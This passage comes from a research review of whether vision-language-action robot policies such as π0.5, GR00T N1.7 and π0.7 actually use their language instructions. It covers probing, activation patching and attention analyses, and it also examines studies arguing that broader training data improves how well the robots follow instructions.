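The labels are more reliable for whether a behaviour was familiar than for its exact type. The two annotators agreed on whether it was familiar in 91% of the trials they both labelled (κ = 0.78), but chose the same one of the seven labels in only 74% (κ = 0.61). On Goal, software also compared the recorded movements with the demonstrations to find the closest match. In 87 of 99 trials that the annotator had labelled as familiar behaviour, the closest demonstration came from the task the annotator had named.

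The overall percentages depend heavily on the mix of changes. The familiar behaviour can still be valid after two of the changes, the 10 cm shift and the new location description, and these account for 72 of the 101 trials counted as following the change. In the 291 trials with other changes, the robot fell back on familiar behaviour 87% of the time and followed the change 10% of the time.

GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly in the same 381 tests. It showed familiar behaviour in 73% of them, followed the change in 14% and moved incoherently in 13%. The share of familiar behaviour was 54% on Spatial, 84% on Object, 72% on Goal and 97% on Long. Its failures on Goal were less orderly than π0.5's, with no coherent movement in 27.5% of trials.

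### When new wording triggers a third task

The clearest cases of unrequested tasks come from the Goal trials in which Chen and colleagues changed at least two of the instruction's verb, object and destination. For example, a change to "put the bowl on the plate", one of the ten demonstrated instructions, might replace both the object and the destination while leaving the scene unchanged.

In 30 such trials, π0.5 never carried out the new request. It performed the original task in seven and moved incoherently in two. In the other 21, the new wording led it to perform a third task, which it had learned under a different instruction.

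On Goal, a policy without the text would perform the original task only about one time in ten, so Chen and colleagues are wrong to argue that a policy that ignored language would mostly have stayed with that task. The 21 switches could therefore come from a policy that follows familiar instructions but chooses a task at random when given an unfamiliar one.

By the same reasoning, staying with the original task on Goal is evidence that the text matters. When only the verb changed, π0.5 kept to the original task in 27 of 33 trials, far more often than expected by chance. Retrieval explains this well if the unchanged object and destination still make the original instruction the closest match. *PerturBot* describes a similar failure, "noun lock-in", in which a policy that has only ever picked up the bowl may grasp it when told to push it.

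### Reading and swapping the internal state

To find out whether the third tasks were random, Chen and colleagues examined π0.5's internal encodings in 45 Goal trials that were labelled "another demonstrated task" when the analysis began. For each trial, they recorded the backbone's final-layer output, which encodes the scene and the altered instruction and is passed to the action module. They then kept the same image, substituted each of the ten demonstrated instructions, and ranked the resulting encodings by similarity to the recorded one.

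The task that the robot had performed ranked first in 34 of the 45 trials and among the top three in 43. Random ranking would put it first in four or five. So when the robot performed a third task, it tended to be the one whose instruction the network encoded most like the instruction it had received.

A simple comparison of the instructions' words that gave rarer words more weight ranked the performed task first in 22 of 45 trials. Shared words predict nearly half of the errors, and the network's encoding contains more information about which task the robot will perform. That information could be which words have similar meanings, and need not include where anything is in the scene.

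The readout is a correlation, so Chen and colleagues also replaced the encoding while the robot was moving. They used the 50 ordered pairs of Object tasks in which the second task's target appears in the first task's scene, with four trials per pair. Each time π0.5 computed new movements, they replaced its encoding with one from the second task's starting image and instruction. The arm ended up closer to the second task's object than to the first's in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of the 200 trials in which they kept the original encoding. A similar replacement in GR00T N1.7 redirected the arm in 121 of 200 trials, compared with none of the controls.

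No trial with a replaced encoding completed the second task in either model. One likely reason is that the inserted encoding never changed, so the action module stopped receiving current information about the scene. The replacement also contained the second task's image, so the redirection cannot be attributed to the instruction alone.

In another test, Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the text by keeping the image fixed and changing only the instruction used to produce the encoding. They had π0.5 compute a single chunk of movements, so the result covers only one short prediction. The change in its movements pointed more towards the demonstrated path for the inserted instruction than towards the paths for other tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 against 0.18 (1 would mean exactly the same direction).

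Li did restore complete tasks in π0 with a gentler intervention. The model still received live images, and Li added internal states, averaged over demonstrations of the task, only at the text positions. With a blank instruction, π0 completed 16% of Goal tasks; with the added states, it completed 82%. A stored, task-specific state can therefore replace the instruction, as the retrieval account predicts. But the test used familiar tasks, for which a grounded policy might also keep such a state.

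### Where ignoring the instruction explains the results as well or better

Outside Goal, π0.5 performed another demonstrated task in only 15 of 261 labelled trials. When Chen and colleagues changed the destination on Spatial, the policy kept the original placement in all 30 trials, as a policy that ignored language would.

Retrieval can also explain this result. The Spatial instructions differ only in where they locate the bowl, so an instruction with a new destination might still be closest to the same demonstrated instruction. But retrieval could also explain a switch to another task, since the closest match may have changed. This flexibility is a weakness. Unless researchers measure similarity before they see the outcome, the account makes few firm predictions about whether the robot will keep to its original task or switch.

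Other experiments also favour the simpler explanation in scenes that reveal the task. Zheng and colleagues tested π0.5 on Long with a new instruction and with a blank one, and it picked up the same object first in 90% of the paired trials. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned policy told to take a different fruit went for the original one in all 10 trials.

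The text still affects the models on Long, however. Wulff and Cangelosi found that reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", strongly changed the internal computations behind the movements of both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, while naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little effect. They compared the predicted movements only with the original demonstration, so their results don't show whether the models interpret the words correctly.

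In the Object suite, the target always stands in one of two places during training. Li showed that two instructions, one for each place, were enough to run all ten tasks, with 94% success for π0 and 99% for OpenVLA-OFT. This could happen because the instruction selects a place, or because the policy ignores the instruction and follows the scene. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) then devised a test on Object in which these two explanations predict different movements.

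Zhang and colleagues kept the scene fixed and asked for an object that had usually stood in a different place during training. They recorded where the gripper first closed. A policy that ignores the text should go to the place used in the scene's original task. A policy that retrieves a memorized behaviour should go to the requested object's usual place, even though something else is there. A grounded policy should go to the object itself.

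OpenVLA-OFT and the compact policy TurboVLA each went to the original task's place in all 100 trials, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. π0 instead went to the requested object's usual place in 197 of 200 trials, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs discrete movement codes, did so in 191. π0.5 went to the requested object's usual place in 157 trials and to the original task's place in 36. It was the only policy that ever closed on the requested object, which it did in two trials.

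So on Object, the three π models behave much as if the instruction retrieves a memorized behaviour, while the other three behave as if they ignore the instruction. All six policies learned from LIBERO demonstrations, so the narrowness of those demonstrations cannot alone determine which shortcut a policy learns.

The instruction can also lose influence during a single trial. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, replaced one Goal instruction with another at different points in π0.5's trials. The policy followed all 64 changes made at the start. When the new instruction named a different object, the policy succeeded in 12 of 48 trials if the change came after 20 steps, and in 1 of 48 if it came after 60.

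A policy that reread its instruction before every chunk should at least have tried to switch. Li and colleagues explain the failure with a version of the indistinguishability argument. Once the arm is moving towards an object, the policy can infer the task from the arm's position and motion, so the imitation loss is the same whether or not it keeps reading the text.

The instruction still influences the policy when the movement so far leaves the choice open. When a new instruction changed only the destination and not the object, π0.5 followed it in all 48 trials where the change came at step 40 or earlier, and in 14 of 16 where it came at step 60. Its success fell sharply at step 80, when the arm was already carrying the bowl towards the old destination.

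## The view that the instruction is represented but does not control the action

When a robot picks up the soup after being asked for milk, its network may still represent the request for milk. Jiang and colleagues argue for this explanation over the alternative, that the network has lost the request. When they asked four policies for a different object, the policies mostly went for the scene's original one. Yet the researchers could still recover the requested object from the internal activity of the two policies they examined. Grant and colleagues partly agree, arguing that policies encode the instruction but rely on it only when the scene leaves the goal open. In π0.5, they also found no significant link between the object named and where the gripper ended up.

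A policy of this kind would move just like one with a vision shortcut, since both would carry out the original task. The two views differ about what happens inside the network. If the policy ignores the text, changing the object's name should not affect how the network computes movements. If the policy represents the name too weakly, the change should affect that computation slightly, and strengthening the representation should make the arm move towards the requested object.

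Under instruction-keyed retrieval, the network would instead encode an unfamiliar instruction much like a demonstrated one and act on that encoding, so the representation would be wrong but would still control the action. Chen and colleagues' readout fits this view, because the encoding usually resembled the instruction for the task that the robot performed. But an encoding can be closest to a familiar instruction and still contain enough detail for a classifier to recover the word that changed. Recovering the requested object therefore cannot distinguish the two views unless researchers also alter the representation and observe the effect on the arm's movement.

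### Recovering the requested object with a linear probe

At every layer of the network, each token has a list of numbers called its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these numbers while leaving the network itself unchanged. Given activations x, it computes a score for each possible answer c and picks the highest:

ĉ = argmax over c of (xᵀW + b)_c

Training adjusts only the weights W and the offsets b. The probe can only add up weighted activations, so if it succeeds on new examples, the information must be present in an easily readable form.

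Jiang and colleagues requested six different objects in each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, which gave 60 combinations of scene and request. Six real scenes gave another 36. They averaged the activations over the instruction's tokens, then trained one probe to identify the requested object and another to identify the scene. Both probes were almost perfectly accurate on held-out examples for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning.

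Fine-tuning had evidently not erased the object's name. But the probe read the positions where the instruction's words enter the network, and the instructions differed only in that name, so a program that compared spellings could have told them apart equally well. The result does not show that either network had connected "milk" with the carton in view. The scene probe is more informative. The words alone do not identify the scene, so the instruction's tokens must have absorbed information from the images.

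Grant and colleagues' probe has a similar weakness. It classified prompts by type, such as correct, blank or negated, with over 99% accuracy, but a network can distinguish a blank prompt from a full one without representing any object.

Researchers can expose such weaknesses with a control task, in which they give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe succeeds, it can reach high accuracy just by recognising words. Jiang and colleagues cite work on such controls but report none of their own. Their probe would probably predict arbitrary labels easily, since their object labels are little more than labels for words.

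Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, set a harder test for OpenVLA, the predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT. Some of their instructions identified the target only by its position relative to another object, without naming the target. Whenever the relation changed, the target they decoded from OpenVLA's activations also changed. This held even for a subset of examples where probes given only the text or the wrong image failed. Together with a random-label control, these checks make a much stronger case that the network represents the target itself.

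OpenVLA's movements hardly reflected the change. Jin and colleagues kept the image fixed and measured the difference between the actions a and a′ that the policy predicted for two instructions:

D(a, a′) = ‖(a − a′) / σ‖

Here σ is the usual spread of each dimension of movement. An action counted as changed if D was larger than 95% of the differences caused by harmless rewording. Naming another object changed the action in 6.8% of 600 cases, and changing the relation did so in 7.7%. Because 5% of harmless rewordings also exceed the threshold by design, changing the target changed the action only slightly more often than rewording the instruction did.

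These comparisons cover a single predicted movement, which could be nearly the same for two objects in roughly the same direction. But the result was similar for targets that were far apart. In 300 paired trials of 20 steps, new instructions also did not reliably redirect a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO. The gap between representation and action was smaller in Octo, another robot policy, whose action changed in 42.7% of cases when the instruction named another object.

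### Reading movements before the network has finished

To see whether a changed instruction reaches the computation of movements, Jiang and colleagues used what they call an action lens. Normally, only the last layer of the action module produces a usable prediction. The lens passes the activations from an earlier layer through the policy's own output stage, as though the computation had ended there. For layer l and denoising step s, this gives a provisional action chunk,

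â(s, l) = x(s) + Δ · v̂(s, l).

x(s) is the partly denoised chunk, v̂ is the direction of change read from layer l, and Δ is the size of the step. The researchers then calculated the mean squared difference between the chunks for the changed and the original instruction, keeping the images, the robot's state and the initial noise the same.

In all four models, naming an absent object generally made the smallest difference, naming another visible object made a larger one, and a random sentence made the largest. The differences tended to grow in later denoising steps. A policy that ignored its text would have shown no difference, so the differences are good evidence that the words affect the action module.

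The measure gives the size of a change in the action but not its direction, so it does not show that instructions affect the action in the right way. A small deflection towards the milk and a meaningless wobble could score the same. Random sentences scored highest, although the robot could not act on most of them, which suggests that the measure partly reflects disruption.

The network could produce the larger effect of visible objects either by relating the noun to the scene or by retrieval. In LIBERO-Object, the visible alternatives are also objects that the policy learned to fetch in other scenes, so their names belong to familiar instructions. The analysis also used only one successful trial per model, and the robot never carried out the altered movements.

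### How much attention the instruction receives

In an attention layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The weights are a poor measure of influence by themselves, because a token can receive a large weight and still contribute very little. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured the contribution itself. For action token i and source token j, they summed the weighted contributions over all layers ℓ and attention heads h, then converted the length of the result into a share:

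e_ij = Σ_ℓ Σ_h A_hij (v_hj W_h)

s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_j′ ‖e_ij′‖

A is the attention weight, v the information that the source token offers, and W the matrix that converts it into the layer's output. Adding up the shares of all instruction tokens gave these results:

| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

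RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. The paper concludes that instruction tokens contribute weakly to the movements. But their share is a quarter of the total, which is large for a few dozen tokens among hundreds of image tokens.

The shares also do not correspond to how much success falls when the instruction changes. When random sentences replaced the instructions, π0.5's success rate on RoboTwin fell by about a third, from 72.8% to 48.9%. It fell about as much on LIBERO-Object, even though the instruction's share was about 15 times larger on LIBERO.

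A more basic problem is that a token's position does not show where its information came from. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) demonstrates this for π0.5, whose image tokens can attend to the instruction. The researchers ran the policy twice with identical images but requested a different object each time. When they copied activations at the image tokens from one run into the other, the predicted movement shifted towards the object requested in the run they were copied from. Since the images were the same, the copied activations must have contained information from the instruction. Jiang and colleagues' measure would count that influence as visual.

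The paper also includes a map of π0.5's attention when the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. Attention from the target's tokens stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot picked up. This is a single example, and the paper does not claim that the attention caused the mistake.

Researchers can test the instruction's influence on the action more directly by blocking attention to selected tokens and seeing what the policy can no longer do. *VLA-Trace* (2026) used these attention knockouts, along with other methods, on π0.5 and OpenVLA. It concludes that the meaning of the instruction partly controls the movements, and that the degree of control depends on the architecture. It also cautions that failures caused by knockouts may not resemble those that occur naturally in unfamiliar situations.

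### From grouping by object to grouping by scene

Jiang and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning rearranges the encoded instructions, using UMAP, a method that plots points with thousands of coordinates in two dimensions and keeps close neighbours together where possible. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's 60 encodings clustered by requested object. Afterwards, they still clustered by object in the first layer, but by scene in intermediate layers. In the final layer they were more scattered, though some grouping by object remained.

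Flat maps can distort distances, so the researchers also broke the encodings down into 12 shared patterns and measured how strongly each pattern appeared in each encoding. They then calculated how much of the variation in a pattern's strength the scene and the requested object each explained:

U_scene = R²(scene and object) − R²(object)

U_object = R²(scene and object) − R²(scene)

R² is the fraction of variation that the listed labels explain, so U_scene is the extra fraction that the scene explains once the object is known. After fine-tuning, U_scene rose and U_object fell for all 12 patterns, at every layer examined from the second onwards.

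This might be how a vision shortcut appears in the network's internal representations. But a grounded policy would also need to bring information about the scene into the instruction's tokens to represent where the named object is. That location depends on the combination of scene and object, and the regression only adds their separate effects, so it would largely count such a representation as unexplained variation. The analysis therefore cannot show whether scene information has displaced the instruction or the network has combined the two. The paper presents the shift as compatible with the robot's errors but does not claim that it causes them.

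### Changing the activations instead of reading them

Grant and colleagues found that, in the last layer of π0.5's action module, the dimensions that best revealed the robot's task were not what kept it on that task. They identified the 20 of the layer's 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished four Goal tasks, then replaced those 20 values with values from a different task. Across five pairs of tasks, the robot still completed its current task every time in three pairs and 67% of the time in a fourth. Replacing all 1,024 values made it fail every time in four of the five pairs.

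Activation patching is a systematic version of this kind of test. Researchers run the network with the correct instruction and save its activations, then run it with a corrupted instruction. Finally, they repeat the corrupted run but insert the saved activations at one layer. The effect of layer ℓ is

effect(ℓ) = M(corrupted run, correct activations at ℓ) − M(corrupted run),

where M is some measure of the output. Wulff and Cangelosi used the error in predicting the demonstrated movement. A negative effect means that restoring the layer brings the prediction closer to the demonstration.

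Researchers applied five kinds of corruption to the instructions at 10,000 moments from LIBERO-Long demonstrations and patched the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Using more general wording or naming absent objects had little effect. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. An empty instruction had a strong effect on both models. Reversed directions had a stronger effect, which was greatest in the early layers. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changed verbs than to changed nouns, while the reverse was true of GR00T N1.7.

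The weak response to object names supports Jiang and colleagues' view, but the strong response to directions counts against any claim that the instruction as a whole has little influence. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had a large effect even though the overall arrangement of the activations barely changed. This is another reason for caution about the clustering results, since the size of a rearrangement may be a poor guide to its effect.

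The results for individual layers are less reliable for π0.5. Patching every layer separately is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects with attribution patching, which multiplies the difference in activations by the local slope of M. This assumes the output changes linearly. When they checked selected layers with full patching, the two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the methods disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative.

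### Why predictions on recorded images are not enough

Wulff and Cangelosi's experiment was open-loop, meaning that the network predicted movements for recorded images and no robot carried them out. In a closed-loop trial, each movement changes the next camera images. A slight deviation at the start might take the arm to a different object, or the network's responses to later images might bring it back to the original one. Open-loop predictions cannot show which would happen.

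The recordings also favour the original task, because in many of the sampled moments the arm is already approaching the original object or carrying it. π0.5 responds much less to a new instruction at that stage than at the start of a trial, so the experiment may underestimate the influence of object names. When the instruction changes from "left" to "right", the error measure penalises a correct response just as it would a random jerk of the arm. The paper recommends closed-loop trials.

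Grant and colleagues did run such trials when they restored the choice of task by editing the backbone's activity. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 139 of 150 trials with the true instruction and in 12 with meaningless filler of the same length. The edit shifted the activations at the filler's positions in a single direction, calculated from the difference between the two texts. At layer 2 of the backbone, it raised completions from 12 to 113. A random direction of the same size gave 6, and a direction taken from another task gave 2.

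This experiment answers the main objections to probes and attention scores because it changes the representation, includes controls and lets the robot act. The view that language lacks control does not hold on Goal, where the scene leaves the task open and the representation of the instruction selects what π0.5 does. But the experiment did not test the edit against another instruction or a scene that pointed to a single task. Nobody has yet shown that, in such a conflict, strengthening the representation of the requested object would make a robot fetch it. Jin and colleagues report that preliminary patching in OpenVLA had little effect, and they make no claim about the cause.

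### Tracing a noun to a movement

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* provides the clearest evidence that an object's name can steer the arm. The study examined three VLA models, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, using 13 pairs of objects, each in two left-right arrangements, and patched activations from one run into another.

Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction asks for the apple. In a second run, the objects have traded places and the instruction asks for the banana, so the correct movement is to the left in both runs. The researchers copy the activations for the word "banana" from the second run into the first. The arm should still go left if the copied activations specify a location, but should go right, to the banana, if they specify an object.

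When the researchers patched the noun in early layers, the predicted movement turned towards the banana in all three models. In later layers, the text tokens held the target's location instead. When the researchers copied these tokens from a run with the same instruction but swapped objects, the predicted movement went to the other side. The action module got this information mainly from one to three middle-to-late layers of the backbone.

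The researchers scored each patch by how far it moved the predicted path τ towards a reference path:

E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_original, τ_reference − τ_original⟩ / ‖τ_reference − τ_original‖²

E measures how far a patch moves the policy's predicted path towards a reference, which is the path the same policy predicts when the instruction names the other object. An E of 0 means no movement towards the reference, and 1 means the patch covered the whole distance. Patching three neighbouring connections between π0.5's backbone and action module gave an E above 0.7. This value shows how much of the policy's own response the patch reproduces, not how often the policy obeys.

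A similar pattern appears in VLA-Adapter, another policy. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that restoring the features of the original wording removed 96.8% of the change in action caused by a paraphrase, while features from the wrong task moved the prediction towards that task. However, the patch was in the last of 24 action blocks, and a large effect is unsurprising so close to the output.

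The three-model experiment covers only the first moment of a trial, in scenes designed around two objects, but it shows that a VLA model can turn a noun into a choice of object and then into a location without a separate grounding component. The gap that Jiang and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable in this type of network. The demonstrations used for fine-tuning are a plausible cause, since LIBERO-Object never rewards a policy for choosing a different object in the same scene.

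## The view that broad training data solves the problem

The main defenders of this view are developers of large robot models. They hold that policies ignore language because their training demonstrations are too narrow, and that this happens less often when the training data shows the same scene with many tasks, described in many ways.

Broad training data might work because it can raise the conditional entropy H(ℓ | o), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the observation is known. In a kitchen where a person is equally likely to ask for any of eight tasks, this entropy is three bits, compared with zero in a scene with only one task, so the network has to use the instruction to fit the demonstrations well. This holds only in scenes with several possible tasks. The argument does not predict what the policy will do in a scene where every demonstration showed the same behaviour,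 so the view depends on evidence that a policy that learned to use instructions in some scenes also uses them in others.

### RT-2 and knowledge from the web

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "vision-language-action model". The team at Google DeepMind wrote each robot movement as a short string of integers and trained vision-language models with up to 55 billion parameters to produce those strings as if they were text. The robot data came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. To keep the models from forgetting what they had learned from the web, the team also included web data in the training, which made up about half of the largest model's examples.

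They claimed that RT-2 could apply familiar movements to words and ideas that never occurred in the robot data, but they did not expect web data to teach the robot new movements. To test this, they ran 38 instructions, such as "move apple to 3", "pick a healthy drink" and "move coke can to taylor swift", five times each per model. The comparison model was RT-1, a much smaller policy trained on the same robot data without a vision-language model. The table gives success rates in percent.

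| Model | Symbols | Reasoning | People | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 16 | 16 | 20 | 17 |
| RT-2, 12 billion parameters | 36 | 43 | 43 | 40 |
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | 82 | 46 | 53 | 60 |

Size alone does not explain the gain. In separate tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, the 5-billion-parameter version averaged 9% when trained from scratch and 42% when started from the pre-trained model. Keeping web data in the training data raised the 42% only to 44%, but raised the 55-billion version from 52% to 63%.

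These results are good evidence that RT-2 used its instructions. Three of the instructions asked for the can to go near an X, a 3 or a Y, and the largest model succeeded in 93% of those trials. If all three symbols lay on the table together, a policy that ignored the text could have succeeded in at most a third of the trials. But nobody had trained RT-2 to do something else with those symbols, so it had no habit from its demonstrations to overcome. The policies that fetch the soup when asked for milk fail when they do have such a habit to overcome.

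Brohan and colleagues reported mostly physical failures. RT-2 was poor at grasping objects by a particular part, such as a handle, and at new or precise movements, such as wiping with a towel or folding. In a tabletop pushing task, a smaller version went to the correct object but could not control it, and a pen rolled off the table. The one weakness closer to language was in reasoning through several layers of indirection. They did not list any case of a robot doing a familiar task instead of the requested one.

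Later developers trained on far more robot data, but adding data can create new shortcuts. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that three policies trained on a large pool of separately collected datasets picked up a coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel.

### What π0.7 receives besides the instruction

Physical Intelligence makes the fullest current case for broad data. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a model with about 5 billion parameters, trained on data from many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes, videos of people, and data from the web. Unusually, they also included failed attempts and recordings of earlier models performing tasks.

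Such mixed data poses a problem for imitation. If a clumsy recording and a skilful one carry the same instruction, the policy learns something in between. The team therefore replaced the instruction ℓ with a longer prompt C, so that training becomes

maximise over θ: E_D [ log π_θ(a | o, C) ], with C = (ℓ, ℓ̂, g, m, c).

- ℓ is the overall task, such as "peel vegetables".
- ℓ̂ is the current subtask, such as "pick up the peeler". During a trial, a high-level policy or a person supplies it.
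- g is a set of up to three subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later or at the end of the subtask.
- m describes the recording: its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake.
- c states whether the actions are commands to the joints or to the gripper's position.

When running the robot, the operators always ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace. The subgoal images come from a separate 14-billion-parameter model, which began as an image generator and editor trained on web data. It uses the robot's current view and the subtask text to generate images of the intended result. It makes new ones whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds.

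Training randomly omits parts of the prompt so that the policy can work when some are missing. Subgoal images appear in 25% of the examples, and 30% of those examples omit the subtask text. The description of the recording is missing from 15% of examples, and when it is present, each of its items has a 5% chance of being left out. Every example includes the control mode.

The low share of subgoal images matters for language because a picture of the finished subtask makes the text almost redundant, as does a scene with only one task. Ai and colleagues limited the images because the model learns much faster with them, since it only has to work out which movement leads from one picture to the next. The limit also leaves three-quarters of the examples without such a picture for the policy to rely on. Because π0.7 was trained on incomplete prompts, leaving out the images at test time should not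 disrupt it in the way that blank instructions seem to disrupt π0.

The subtask labels are probably just as important. They split a single recording of someone tidying a kitchen into segments that show the same room but have different instructions, which makes the instructions informative. A policy may still be able to infer part of the instruction from the images, since an arm already on the fridge handle shows what comes next.

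### Unfamiliar rooms and unusual phrases

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that did not appear in its training data. They set up 14 scenarios, each a sequence of three to six instructions to move or tidy objects, use furniture or clean up spills, and measured the share of instructions that the robot followed. They report a high share for π0.7, clearly above those for π0.5 and its successor π0.6. They plot the scores as bars without printed values and do not give the number of trials, so the size and uncertainty of the advantage are hard to judge.

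The rooms were deliberately cluttered so that the robot could have done many things. This partly answers an objection from *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark whose scenes are designed to make the text necessary. If the intended object stands out, or only one action is feasible, a policy may do the same thing whether the instruction is specific, generic or empty. For example, it might wipe up a spill on a clean counter whatever it was told. Only changing the target named in the instruction, while keeping the room the same, could rule this out.

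A test on an office desk came closer to this. All the models followed ordinary instructions such as "pick up the spoon" or "put the spoon to the left of the fork". The team then used phrases unlike those in the training data, including "pick up the object I would use to eat soup" and a request for whichever fruit lay on the biggest plate. π0.7 did better than the older models on these, and better still with subgoal images. The gain from subgoal images shows that part of the understanding came from the image generator, which can work out that the object is a spoon and draw the gripper holding it. The policy then only has to bring about the scene in the picture.

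Requests that took several steps were harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, describes a robot told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, it completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, so its ability to follow short commands was well ahead of its ability to plan a task from a single instruction.

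It is also unclear how new such tasks were. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they can't say definitively which tasks the model had never seen. They argue that generalization consists of recombining familiar pieces. This uncertainty matters less for the question of obedience, because a robot that combines old movements in the order the instruction requires is still following it.

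### Dishes in the trash and food back in the fridge

The most relevant experiments give the robot an instruction that conflicts with the behavior it usually sees in demonstrations. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that if a robot always does the same thing in a scene, a model trained on those recordings "will often ignore language in these scenes". They built two tasks to test whether π0.7 could avoid this.

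In the training data, a robot clearing a table puts trash in the trash bin and dishes in the dish bin. In the "Reverse Bussing" task, the robot was told to do the opposite. It had to sort 12 objects and got a point for each of the seven dishes and utensils it put in the trash bin and each of the five pieces of trash it put in the dish bin. A robot that followed the pattern in its training data would score 0, and one that chose bins at random would average 6, so a high score is strong evidence that the instruction overrode the trained pattern.

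The other task reversed a routine in which the robot moves food from the fridge to the microwave. The company had not collected data for the opposite direction. The robot could earn six points: one for taking the plate out of the microwave, one for putting it in the fridge, and four for opening and closing the two doors. This score is a weaker measure of obedience because a robot attempting the familiar routine would also open and close both doors. As the scoring rules are written, it could earn up to four points without moving the plate.

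π0.7 made considerably more progress than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks. But on the fridge task the subgoal images were, in the paper's word, "critical" for success. The text alone did not reliably get the policy to reverse the routine. The image generator had to turn the instruction into a picture of the desired result first.

Whether this counts as success depends on whether one judges the complete system or only the policy that produces the actions. The complete system did follow the instruction, since the pictures came from the text and not from a person. The policy could evidently carry out the movements once it had a picture of the goal, so its difficulty without the picture was in getting from the words to the goal, which is also where narrowly trained policies fail. This complication does not apply to Reverse Bussing, because the paper describes the images as critical only for the fridge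 task.

### How much of the improvement comes from the data

π0.5 and π0.6 had broad training too, and both struggled with the reversed tasks. This counts against the simplest version of the view, in which a wide range of data is enough. π0.7 differs from them in several ways at once, with more varied data, richer prompts, a memory of recent images and the option of subgoal images, so the comparison cannot show which change made it more obedient.

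Ai and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of variety. They trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on short tasks for which the company had collected no data, although both had the same amount of training data. In another experiment, they trained two laundry-folding models on each of four successively larger and lower-quality sets of recordings, one with the descriptions of speed and quality and one without. More data kept improving the models trained with the descriptions, but could make those trained without them worse.

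Both experiments support the claim that varied, well-described data makes a more capable robot. Neither used the reversed tasks, nor any other scene in which the instruction conflicts with a habit. (Later experiments by other groups, which hold the number of demonstrations fixed and change what they pair together, address that more directly.)

### Similar results from GE-Act 2.0

*GE-Act 2.0* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a second large model and reports exact scores and trial counts, which the π0.7 paper does not. Liu and colleagues built a world-action model, connected its video and action components using 30,000 hours of data, and tested it on a real robot in new scenes without fine-tuning. Each scene contained several possible targets, and each of 59 instructions specified one target by name, colour, size, shape, position or order. The robot tried each instruction five times.

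In 83.1% of the 295 trials, the policy touched the right object or container and no other, and in 72.9% it completed the task. The scenes had several equally feasible targets, so a policy that ignored its instructions could not have come close to these rates. Like Physical Intelligence, the developers tested their own model, but the design of their test makes the result much easier to interpret.

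The errors partly fit the idea that robots follow instructions better when the training data covers them well. Phrases such as "second from the left" made up 0.13% of the training instructions, and the robot reached the correct target and no other in 13.3% of picking trials and 26.7% of placing trials. Words for shape were also rare, at 0.67%, yet the robot followed them 90% of the time, so frequency can't fully explain the errors.

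Increasing the final training data from 300 to 30,000 hours raised the model's average success on 100 tasks from 17.1% to 44.1% on the robot that supplied most of the data. The developers did not measure how well the model followed instructions across the same range. In a smaller experiment, though, versions with only 300 hours of final training, after extensive pre-training, already went to the correct object out of four in 87.5% to 95% of 40 trials. Reaching for a named object seems to have needed far less of the final training data than handling it.

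As with RT-2, the main test used scenes for which no task had been demonstrated. *GE-Act 2.0* reports only single illustrative trials of conflicts between instruction and habit. In one, the robot put a cup into a shoebox as instructed, although a shoe stood beside it. In another, the instruction changed just as the gripper reached a cup, and the robot moved briefly towards the old target before going to the new one. Earlier, weaker versions had often carried on with the first object, much as π0.5 does on LIBERO-Goal.

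### Broad pre-training followed by narrow fine-tuning

Many users fine-tune a broadly trained model on their own robot and a few tasks, and the view predicts that this is when the model stops following instructions. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such policies, using publicly available checkpoints whose last stage of training was on RoboTwin 2.0. Its tests are based on block tasks for which the RoboTwin demonstrations have one fixed goal per task, so the instruction never has to distinguish between objects.

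The researchers restarted each test scene from the same initial state several times, asking for a different object each time. They counted a state as a success only if the robot moved the requested object first in every run. A policy that always moved the same object would score 0%, and one that chose at random each time would score 16%. Ten checkpoints together scored 3.9% on 1,000 states. In 68% of the states, the robot moved the same object whatever the instruction. An agent based on GPT-6, which controlled the robot through software tools, scored 88% on 50 states, so the requests were clear and feasible.

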